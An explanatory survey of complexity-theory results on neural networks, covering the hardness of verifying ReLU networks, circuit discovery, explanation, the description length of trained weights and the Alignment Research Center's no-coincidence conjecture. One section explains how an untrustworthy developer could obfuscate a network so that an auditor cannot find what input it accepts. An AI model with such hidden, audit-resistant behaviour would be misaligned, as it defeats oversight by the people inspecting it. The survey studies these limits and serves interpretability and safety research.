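In *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning* (1988), Judd found that some networks of limited depth can be trained quickly if their parts overlap like links in a chain, but that training them is NP-complete if the parts overlap like squares in a grid. He left open the case of deep networks with a regular triangular layout, which Síma proved NP-complete in *Loading Deep Networks Is Hard* (1994).

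Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, conclude from Blum and Rivest that the existence of good weights is no reason in general to expect training to find them. Training's success in practice must therefore depend on something about the networks and data that people use. Researchers who took the theorems as a reason to avoid neural networks, as LeCun complained some did, inferred more than the theorems proved.

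By 1988 there was a valid proof that training neural networks is intractable, yet within 25 years training them was routine. The later theorems may also be poor guides to what is possible in practice.

### Checking every possible input

A guarantee has to hold for all inputs, not just for a set of examples. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has any input that violates a given property. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired flaws in the proof.

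The idea is that a ReLU can act as a test of a logical statement. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and take the clause "x or y or not z". It is false only when x and y are 0 and z is 1. The unit

ReLU(z − x − y)

outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. In the same way, ReLU(x − z) detects when "not x or z" is false, and ReLU(y + z − 1) detects when "not y or not z" is false. Now let the network's output be 3 minus the sum of these three units. It reaches 3 only if all three clauses are true, as they are when x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1.

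The satisfiability problem (SAT), the best-known NP-complete problem, is to decide whether any values of the variables make every clause in a list true. For 500 clauses, this is the same as deciding whether a network's output can reach 500, if the network adds up 500 units that each output 1 when their clause is true and 0 otherwise.

Most networks also accept numbers between 0 and 1, which creates a loophole. If x, y and z are all ½, none of the three units turns on, and the output is 3 even though ½ is neither true nor false. Two more ReLUs for each input close the loophole. The quantity

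ReLU(2x) − 2 × ReLU(2x − 1)

is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, with the same rise and fall as the output of the exclusive-or network. Once this is subtracted for each input, the output can reach 3 only at zeros and ones that make every clause true. The resulting network has just one hidden layer. A program that could quickly prove, for any such network, that the output never reaches a given value would settle every SAT problem.

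### How verifiers work

Programs called verifiers try to prove such properties anyway. Suppose the task is to prove that the output of the exclusive-or network never exceeds 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of each unit. The inputs add up to a number s between 0 and 2, so hidden unit A is between 0 and 2 and hidden unit B is between 0 and 1. The output is A − 2B when that is positive, so it can be at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, because the method ignores that A reaches 2 only when B is on.

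The earlier proof about this network avoided the problem by treating s below 1, where B is off, separately from s above 1, where B is on. But each unit can be on or off, so 300 units could give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A good verifier uses ranges to rule out most of these cases in large batches, but nobody can guarantee that this will always work.

Many combinations of on and off units never occur, especially when there are few inputs. In a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units each, at most about n^(h × d) combinations occur. This bound gave researchers some hope that networks with few inputs would be easy to check. Whether they are easy to check matters for large networks too, because people often assume that realistic data vary in only a few ways.

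Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, first released in 2025, give a discouraging answer. Their result depends on how the difficulty grows. Suppose we want to find k wedding guests who all know one another. Among 60 guests there are 34,220 groups of three to try, but about 75 billion groups of ten, because the number of groups grows roughly as 60 to the power k. Some other problems have methods that take about 2^k × 60² steps, or only 3.7 million when k is 10. These problems are called fixed-parameter tractable because they stay manageable as long as k is small. Finding guests who all know one another is W[1]-hard, so most computer scientists believe it has no such method. They believe that the classes W[2], W[3] and so on contain even harder problems.

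Froese and colleagues turn the problem of the k guests into a network with one hidden layer, whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to k. The network's output can rise above zero exactly when there are k such guests. Checking whether the output can ever be positive is therefore W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, and each extra hidden layer raises the class by one level. If SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, as most experts think, no method can do much better than trying every combination that occurs. If the number of layers can grow, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input.

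### The networks that verifiers can handle

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier in 2017 on experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 hidden units, and some of the proofs took hours. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, and the standard tests now include networks that classify handwritten digits, traffic signs and small photographs. The verifier often has to prove that an image keeps its label when every pixel changes very slightly.

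There is no single limit on the size of network that can be verified, because a proof gets harder as the inputs are allowed to vary more. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) acknowledge in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models, though advancing rapidly. None of these tests comes close to a proof covering every possible prompt to a large chatbot.

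### Explaining a single decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, asked how hard it is to compute an explanation. They imagine a journal that uses a machine to accept or reject papers. The editor could tell a rejected author the smallest change that would get the paper accepted. The editor could also give a sufficient reason for the rejection, such as that the machine rejects every paper with more than ten pages and small type, or say what share of papers with certain features the machine accepts.

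These questions belong to different classes of difficulty, which we can compare with the help of the wedding.

| Class | Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Is there a solution, where a proposed one is quick to check? | Is there a plan that separates every feuding pair? |
| coNP | Is something true in every case, where a counterexample is quick to check? | Does every plan put a feuding pair together? |
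| Σ₂ᵖ | Is there a choice that works whatever happens next? | Can the family sit so that no arrangement of the friends causes a quarrel? |
| #P | How many solutions are there? | How many plans separate every feuding pair? |

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as hard as everything in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Σ₂ᵖ problems are probably harder than NP problems, because even checking a proposed answer may take a long search. For example, finding the shortest sufficient reason requires choosing a few features of the paper and then showing that no change to the rest alters the verdict.

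Barceló and colleagues compared decision diagrams, perceptrons and neural networks with hidden layers of ReLUs. A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which no path repeats a question. A perceptron is a single threshold unit. "Fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
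| Smallest change that alters the answer | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Shortest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Whether a given reason is sufficient | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Number of inputs with given features that get a yes | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The table is consistent with the common belief that networks are harder to explain than flowcharts. It also shows why a hardness theorem doesn't prove that people can't understand something. People can follow a flowchart step by step, but finding its shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete. At least one question about even a single unit is #P-complete. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right measure of how well people can understand a model.

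### Circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know which parts of a network produced a given answer. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, define several versions of this question for networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Such networks make up much of today's language models.

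A sufficient circuit is a set of units that reproduces the network's behaviour when all other units are switched off. It is local if it does this for a particular input or a restricted set of inputs, and global if it does this for all of them. In the exclusive-or network, hidden unit A and the output unit form a sufficient circuit for the input 0, 1, because unit B is already off for that input. The same circuit also works for 1, 0 and for 0, 0, so a researcher who tested only these three inputs would conclude that unit B does nothing. But for 1, 1 the circuit outputs 2 instead of 0, so it is not globally sufficient.

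Researchers usually want a small circuit, and "small" can be defined in several ways. Hadad and colleagues illustrate these definitions with six components that each compute a value from two on-off inputs, x and y. The output is 1 when an odd number of those values are 1.

- Component 1 copies y.
- Components 2 and 3 both copy x.
- Components 4 and 5 both compute the exclusive-or of x and y.
- Component 6 is always 0.

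Components 2 and 3 cancel out, and so do 4 and 5, so the output always equals y.

| Type of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one known component breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Minimal | Removing any selection of components breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Smallest | No other sufficient circuit has fewer components | 1 |

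This example also shows a problem that faster computers would not solve. Component 1 gets y by copying it, while components 2 and 4 get y by combining x with the exclusive-or of x and y. Both circuits reproduce the output perfectly and need every one of their components, but they suggest different explanations of how the network works. Proving that a circuit is sufficient and minimal therefore doesn't show that it is the only correct explanation.

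### Which circuit questions are hard

The next table summarises the main results of Adolfi and colleagues. The fourth column gives the difficulty when the network is shallow and the circuit is small. In the last column, "no" means that no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the best one, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it. All this assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, or a similar assumption for the other classes.

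| Question | One input | All inputs | Shallow network, small circuit | Can it be approximated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most k units? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | W[1]-hard | No |
| Is there a minimal one with at most k units? | NP-complete | NP-hard | W[1]-hard | Open |
| Can removing at most k units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard | W[1]-hard | No |
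| Can copying the activity of at most k units from another input bring about that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard | W[2]-hard | No |
| Do at most k units include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard | W[1]-hard | No |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard | Hard | Not applicable |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Fast | Open | Fast for one input | Not needed |
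| Find units that respond to one given set of inputs and not to another | Fast | Open | Fast for given inputs | Not needed |

Looking for a global circuit is harder than looking for a local one because checking even one candidate is a verification problem that requires proving the circuit and the network agree on every input.

Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find. If we switch off a network's units one at a time, in any order, the network behaves correctly at the start and, if the behaviour depends on the units at all, incorrectly at the end. At some point, then, switching off one more unit must break it. We can find that point by first testing the network with half the units off. If it still works, the break comes later, and if not, it comes earlier. Each test halves the remaining possibilities, so about 20 tests are enough for a million units.

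Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of a popular automatic method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. The method tests components one at a time and removes each one if the behaviour hardly changes without it. It is too fast to be solving the hard problems in every case, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can look convincing while containing many unnecessary parts and failing on other inputs.

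### Networks that could hide how they work

The theorems so far show that no fast method works for every network. An argument from cryptography leads to a stronger conclusion, that no one could interpret certain kinds of network, however advanced the science.

Small networks can compute logical operations. When x and y are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y", and 1 − x computes "not x". These two operations are enough to build any digital circuit, so for every circuit there is a network of similar size that computes the same function.

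A digital circuit can check a password by scrambling whatever the user types and comparing the result with a stored scrambled version of the password. If the scrambling is easy to do but hard to undo, as cryptographers believe certain methods are, someone could read the whole circuit without being able to find the password. If a neural network did the same thing, someone could inspect every weight and still be unable to find the one input it accepts.

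Cryptographers can also disguise an entire program, a technique known as obfuscation. Under assumptions that many of them accept, they can rewrite any circuit so that nobody can tell in a reasonable time which of two circuits with the same size and behaviour it came from. A stronger guarantee, that the rewritten program reveals only its outputs, is impossible for some programs.

If those assumptions hold, no amount of research would make every network understandable. But someone designed these circuits to hide something, which is not a goal of ordinary training. Training may not even be able to find them, because functions that look random to anyone without a key are hard to learn from examples, for much the same reason that ciphers are hard to break. The argument should therefore worry an auditor inspecting a network from an untrustworthy developer more than a scientist studying an ordinary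 one.

### Why Rice's theorem does not settle it

People sometimes cite a more sweeping result, which Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no program can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. It would follow that nobody can build a general checker for safety or any other such property.

Rice's theorem relies on the fact that some programs run forever and no algorithm can always tell which ones. A network with a fixed number of layers finishes after a fixed number of steps. It also has a finite number of possible inputs, because a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. A program could in principle check them all, but even 100 on-off inputs have too many combinations for that to be practical. Theorems about how long a computation takes are therefore more relevant here than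 theorems about what is computable at all.

A chatbot reads back its own words as it writes, so it can run for much longer than a single pass through the network. The number of possible cases is still finite if its text and memory have a maximum length. Rice's theorem would apply to an idealised chatbot with unlimited memory. Chaitin's theorem, which limits what can be proved about how short a description can be, must be applied with similar care.

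### Whether trained networks are among the hard cases

The main objection to all these theorems is that they concern the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues say that they did not examine the weights that training produces, which might have structure that makes the questions easier. They rule out fast methods that are right in all but a small number of cases, but that number is so small that a fast method that failed on one network in a billion could still be possible.

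People also solve many NP-hard problems in practice. Chemists calculate the properties of molecules, and chip designers routinely use SAT solvers on formulas with enormous numbers of clauses. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using these solvers to find local circuits, since any NP-complete problem can be translated into SAT. This probably won't work for global circuits, because finding them is a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. SAT solvers also fail on formulas that encode a good cipher, and nobody can always tell in advance which formulas will be easy.

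Another approach is to consider only realistic inputs, since random pixels hardly matter to someone classifying photographs. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) prove in *Hard to Explain* that this can make explanation harder. In their example, a decision tree labels simple images as "0" or "1". A sufficient reason is a set of pixels that fixes the label whatever the other pixels are. An algorithm can quickly find a set that would stop being sufficient if any pixel were removed.

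Now suppose that only realistic images count, and that a neural network classifies images as realistic or not. To show that some pixels are a sufficient reason for the tree's label, one has to show that the network rejects every image that has those pixels but gets the other label from the tree. This requires determining whether a network accepts at least one input, a problem that can encode SAT, so the task becomes NP-hard. The difficulty comes from using a network to describe what is realistic. A simpler description might avoid it, but nobody has one for photographs or ordinary text.

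Hadad and colleagues tried to find circuits with guarantees despite the theorems. They join the full network and the candidate circuit into one larger network with shared inputs. They then use a verifier to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input within a small distance of certain sample images. Their program starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds. They compared this with the usual practice of testing the circuit only on the samples.

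| Images | Time, samples only | Circuits that held up nearby | Average size | Time, with proof | Circuits that held up nearby | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 16.5 | 2,971 s | 100% | 19.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 12.6 | 612 s | 100% | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 28.9 | 991 s | 100% | 29.6 |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 5.8 | 180 s | 100% | 6.8 |

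The sizes are in units for the digits and in filters for the rest. A filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. The circuits with proofs were only slightly larger than the others but took thousands of times as long to find.

In some runs, Hadad and colleagues showed that a circuit was the smallest possible. They looked for small groups of components from which every sufficient circuit must include at least one member. No sufficient circuit can be smaller than the smallest set that includes a member of every group, and some of the circuits they found were exactly that size. Finding this lower limit is an NP-complete problem, but modern solvers often handle it well. The method also requires that a sufficient circuit stay sufficient when components are added. The six-component example does not meet this condition, since component 1 works alone but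 not together with component 2.

This is good evidence that an NP-hard question can have a useful answer for a small trained network. But the guarantees cover only inputs very close to the chosen images, and they don't show what the filters in the circuit do. A person still has to work that out, and none of the theorems measures how hard that is.

Nobody has proved that trained networks are easy cases. A proof would have to identify a property that training reliably produces and show that it makes the questions fast to answer. The success of training is an encouraging precedent, but perhaps not a close one. Engineers have spent decades selecting designs that train well, as Rahimi and Recht observed, but have put far less effort into selecting designs that are easy to verify or explain.

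Restricting a network's design can make some of these questions easier to answer, but it also limits what the network can compute. Computing how sharply a network's output can change as its inputs change is NP-hard in general. Froese and colleagues prove that one version of this problem can be solved quickly for input-convex networks, which can compute only bowl-shaped functions. But such a network can't produce an output that rises and then falls, as the output of the exclusive-or network does when its inputs go from 0 to 1 together.

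## Whether a trained network has a short description, 2019 to 2026

The theorems about circuits and guarantees concern how long it takes to find an explanation. A separate worry is that a large trained network has no short explanation. If no description of what the network does is much shorter than the network itself, faster computers and better methods won't help anyone understand the whole of it.

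An object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints it. "Print 01 five hundred times" completely describes a string of a thousand digits, but the results of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can understand those lines, but training then produces millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how the trained network works. They conclude that people can understand a network's design, objective and learning rule, but perhaps not the trained network itself.

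Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similar set of rules for Go, although writers of instruction books have long tried. Any short list leaves out many rules that together matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording expect a system with a broad range of human abilities to be even harder to compress, since people can play Go and do much else.

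Lillicrap and Kording's main reason is that the world is full of peculiarities. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a person or a network has to learn them separately. For the same reason, they doubt that anyone will find a short description of the brain like the one physicists have for a gas. The molecules of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime's experience.

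Lillicrap and Kording also suggest a demanding test of understanding, which is whether a programmer with the right intermediate language could write a strong Go player or image classifier without training one. In 2019 nobody could. Researchers had struggled to shrink ImageNet classifiers below about 100,000 weights, and even the small ones were unreadable. But Lillicrap and Kording concede that many things that seemed impossible have turned out to be possible. If understanding such networks really is impossible, they write, people should look for a way to prove it.

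AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that a short program and a random seed are in principle enough to describe AlphaZero completely. The program contains the rules of the game and the learning procedure, and running it produces the weights. By the strict definition, then, AlphaZero has a short description. But a useful description also has to be quick to use. Running this program takes an enormous amount of computing, and reading it doesn't explain why AlphaZero prefers one move to another.

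### Wolfram's grids

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software company founder, centred a 2024 essay, *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, on this problem of time. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by running every step.

His best-known example, from the 1980s, is rule 30, which acts on a row of zeros and ones. If a cell and its right neighbour are both 0, the cell's next value is its left neighbour's current value. Otherwise, it is the opposite of that value. Starting from a single 1, the rule produces 111, then 11001, then 1101111, then 110010001. The middle digits, including the starting 1, are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The rule is easy to learn, but nobody knows a way to find the billionth middle digit that is much quicker than working through the rows.

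For the 2024 essay, Wolfram trained systems of this kind. He took a grid in which each position could follow either of two simple rules, and looked for grids where a pattern starting from one black cell would die out after a chosen number of steps. A program repeatedly changed the rule at one random position and kept the change if the result was no worse. This usually succeeded. Different runs produced different grids, and Wolfram could see that each one worked but could not find a general principle behind it. He compares training to building a wall from irregular stones that happen to fit, where an engineer would use bricks. He suspects that large neural networks succeed in much the same way, and that there may be no general explanation of how they do it.

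These grids show that training can find solutions with no evident plan. They are weaker evidence about networks trained on language or photographs, because a pattern's lifetime is an arbitrary goal, and a network has little to discover from it except ways of meeting it. Irreducibility is also hard to establish. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether there is a substantial shortcut for finding rule 30's middle digits, so the case for even his simplest example is that nobody has found one. He also holds that people can predict some features of every irreducible process without running it, as forecasters predict averages in the weather.

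### Yampolskiy's dilemma

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in a 2019 paper and a 2024 book that advanced AI systems will make some decisions that nobody can explain, and others whose correct explanation people could not follow. He reasoned that a complete account of a large network's decision will be too long for anyone to take in, because it includes everything that affected the decision, and that a simplified account is inaccurate because it leaves things out.

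This is right about complete explanations, but every scientific explanation omits something, and that doesn't always make it wrong. Carnot's limit on engine efficiency, for example, doesn't describe individual steam molecules. Simon and colleagues make the same point about their theory of training when they observe that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as large as the world.

Whether an omission matters depends on the question, and one can often test it. Suppose a bank's network uses a hundred facts about each applicant, and the bank tells one applicant that it refused her because of her debts. The explanation left out nothing she needed if no realistic change to the other 99 facts would have reversed the decision, but it was misleading if many small changes together would have. Yampolskiy's argument is strongest for decisions that many small changes could reverse, but he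 doesn't show how common they are.

### How many bits a weight holds

Experiments give a rough idea of how long a complete description would have to be. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented biographies. For each person, a program chose at random from 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and two pronouns. Recording a birth date takes about 16 bits, and recording all six choices takes about 48. Because the choices are random, no description of them can be much shorter.

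The largest set described 20 million people, whose names and details take about a billion bits to record. Allen-Zhu and Li found that well-trained models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits of such knowledge per weight, so a model would need roughly 500 million weights to learn the whole set. Models reached 2 bits only when training showed them each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per weight.

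A computer usually stores each weight in 16 or 32 bits, far more than 2. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights to 8 bits after training, the models lost no knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per weight.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings in place of biographies and measured how much better than chance a trained model predicted them. They estimated that the model stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits held nothing useful.

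For a model with eight billion weights, filled to capacity, these figures give a minimum description length:

| Bits per weight | Total | Size on disk |
|---|---|---|
| 2, from biographies | 16 billion bits | 2 GB |
| 3.6, from random strings | 28.8 billion bits | 3.6 GB |
| 32, the weights as stored | 256 billion bits | 32 GB |

A full description could therefore be about nine to sixteen times shorter than the file of weights but would still be far too long to read. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain 20.5 billion words and less than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

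The calculation assumes that a model trained on ordinary text is as full as one trained on random facts, which nobody has shown. Morris and colleagues derive their estimate from a table of models, the largest of which has 6.86 million weights, less than a thousandth of eight billion. They cite one eight-billion-weight model whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, some 2,000 times the model's estimated capacity, so it must have discarded most of the detail or replaced it with general patterns. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised until they were full and then began to rely on patterns.

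Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, think earlier researchers underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and tuned too little. Basareh's team trained small models for up to 40,000 passes through as many as 49,920 random facts. The width a model needed to learn every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each extra unit of width multiplied the number of facts it could learn.

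The researchers count the embedding table separately, so this result does not rule out a fixed number of bits per weight. The table holds a list of trained numbers for every name in the data, and it grows with the number of facts. A one-layer model of width 8 has 888 weights outside the table. Even at 32 bits each, these can hold no more than about 28,000 bits, so the model must store most of a large set of random facts in the table. Better training may well fit more into each weight, but that would make the shortest possible description of a full model longer.

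### Facts and procedures

Most people don't need to know every fact stored in a network to understand how it works. A telephone directory may have a million entries, and no description much shorter than the directory will give every number, but anyone can explain in a sentence how it is arranged and how to look someone up. Similarly, a chatbot's facts may take up gigabytes while the procedures that find and combine them are fairly short.

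*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) offers some evidence that the two behave differently. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year an obscure institution was founded. Even if the year is known to lie between 1500 and 2025, specifying it takes about 9 more bits. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights.

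Small models have improved quickly on tests of reasoning, and a 2026 model with 7 billion weights can match a 2023 model with 70 billion. But when Li tested models on obscure facts, he found no detectable improvement over time among models of the same size. This suggests that developers have learned to fit skills, but not facts, into fewer weights.

Some of the link with size comes from the test itself, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This is less of a problem when he compares models of the same size from different years. His results also can't show how long the remaining procedures are, and a skill that fits into a billion weights is still far from something a person could read.

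Small experiments provide some direct evidence that learning a procedure shortens a network's description. A network sometimes memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly, which researchers call grokking. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network's description length typically falls when this happens. This makes sense for a task such as addition, because a table of the sums of all pairs of numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, while the rule that replaces it can be written in a few lines.

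The Alignment Research Center researcher who discussed AlphaZero uses a related measure called sophistication, which counts only the part of a description that captures structure and omits details that look like chance. A random string has a very long shortest description but low sophistication, because "it's random" covers everything important about it. If the facts about balloons and founding years count as details, a network could have a description length of 16 billion bits and a sophistication far below that. Nobody has measured how much of the information in a large model's weights is structure and how much is detail.

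Separating out a network's stored facts may not leave a short description. A strong Go player's knowledge of positions all follows from a page of rules, so it contains no facts about the outside world, yet nobody has reduced it to a short procedure. If much of what a chatbot does resembles judging a Go position, with thousands of rules of thumb that each matter a little, the description will still be very long without the stored facts.

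### What Chaitin's theorem rules out

Lillicrap and Kording wanted a proof that such networks are impossible to understand, if that is the case. But a theorem Gregory Chaitin published in the early 1970s shows that the most sweeping version of their claim cannot be proved for any particular large network.

It is easy to prove that most objects have no short description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits. It is harder to prove that a particular string has no short description.

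A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that lets a computer check proofs. For any such system that proves nothing false, a program can generate every possible proof in the system, one after another. When it reaches a proof that some particular string has no description shorter than a billion bits, it prints that string and stops.

Suppose that the program, including the axioms and rules, is 100,000 bits long, and that writing "a billion" in it takes another 30 bits. If it ever stopped, this 100,030-bit program would have printed a string that has no description shorter than a billion bits. That is a contradiction, so the program never stops, and the system contains no such proof for any string. The same reasoning works for any figure well above the length of the program. Adding axioms raises the limit by only about the number of bits needed to write them down.

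The weights of a large network can be written as one long string. By the earlier estimate, a full eight-billion-weight model needs at least 16 billion bits to describe. Proving that this particular model has no shorter description would require axioms about as long as the description itself.

The theorem covers descriptions of every kind, including programs that would take longer than the age of the universe to run. If only descriptions that work within a set time count, a computer could in principle settle the question by trying them all, though there are far too many to try in practice. Allen-Zhu and Li picked their biographies at random, so people can be practically certain, even without a proof, that those biographies have no much shorter description. Nobody picked the facts about the real world at random, so people can't be as confident about a chatbot.

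Someone who thinks a network has a short description can therefore settle the dispute by producing one, while someone who thinks it has none, not even a slow or obscure one, can only point to failed attempts. But people who find networks incomprehensible usually need only the weaker claim that no description is both short enough for a person to read and quick enough to use, and Chaitin's theorem doesn't rule out proving that.

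### Whether different networks learn the same thing

If separately trained networks ended up with the same internal organisation, researchers could describe it once and reuse the description. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed that this is happening. They compared networks' representations, the patterns of activity that each picture or sentence produces inside a network, and argued that these become more alike as networks get larger, even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text. They thought the networks were converging on a shared statistical model of the world, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

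Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the scores behind this claim rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. One popular score compares the overall pattern of activity in two layers, and should be close to zero when the activity is random and unrelated. But with 1,000 images, the score for such activity averages about 0.09 for layers of 100 units and about 0.5 for layers of 1,000, so wide networks seem alike by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

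To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the images for one of the networks, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a boat. They recalculated the scores many times, choosing the best pair of layers again each time, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The trend towards convergence in overall patterns largely disappeared.

Another kind of score survived. It counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other. With 1,000 items, unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent of neighbours, whatever their width. Real networks shared significantly more, even between images and text, but the distances to those neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues propose that networks converge only on which things are close to each other, and they name this view after Aristotle.

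*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports a similar result when networks must match in the strength of each relation as well as its existence. Larger vision models generally matched better under a loose standard, but only about 5 per cent of the agreement remained under a much stricter one.

The shared neighbourhoods are evidence that networks learn structure from the world rather than arbitrary arrangements, and they would make it easier to carry an explanation from one model to the next. But two networks can place photographs of dogs together for quite different reasons, and any good classifier has to do something similar. Agreement between networks also doesn't show that they have a short description, because the structure they share may itself take a long description.

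### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center, a group that looks for mathematical ways to make AI systems safe, is betting that trained networks can be explained in full. Its argument starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of π, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if nobody could find a proof.

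The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. Such a circuit maps 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings, and no two inputs have the same output. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

If n is 10, the circuit handles 30 bits, and about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there would be about 1,024 such cases on average. The chance of there being none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. A circuit with no such cases therefore probably has some special structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has none, because it always turns the zeros at the end of the input into ones.

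The conjecture says that there is a fast checking program V, which receives a circuit C and a piece of advice π, such that:

- for every circuit C with property P, some π makes V accept, and the length of π grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of C;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice in effect points to the circuit's structure. It need not be a proof, since V may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as these are rare among random ones. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean that whenever a search problem has no solution, there is a short, quickly checked proof that it has none, which most computer scientists think is false.

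Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center suspects that, if true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because some circuit might have the property by chance, and it may be impossible to rule that out. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies much stronger ones. Refuting one of the stronger versions would therefore show that either the assumption or the original conjecture is false.

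A trained network is also unlikely to arise by chance, since it makes far fewer errors than a network with random weights. If striking regularities always have explanations that a computer can check, its low error rate should have one too. But the argument extends from circuits to networks only by analogy, and even the full conjecture would imply only that an explanation exists and wouldn't provide a way to find it.

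According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation of a trained network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm is meant to use it to estimate how often the network will do something dangerous. Suppose that a disaster requires three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. Running the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ of them to see one disaster. If the explanation identified the three conditions, the algorithm could estimate the frequency of each separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the three frequencies.

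In 2026 the group reported, in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a method that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was sometimes as accurate as running them on random inputs, with less than a hundredth of the computation. The paper covers only networks whose weights are still random. The method assumes that the activity in each layer stays close to a bell-shaped distribution, and training can cause important departures from that distribution.

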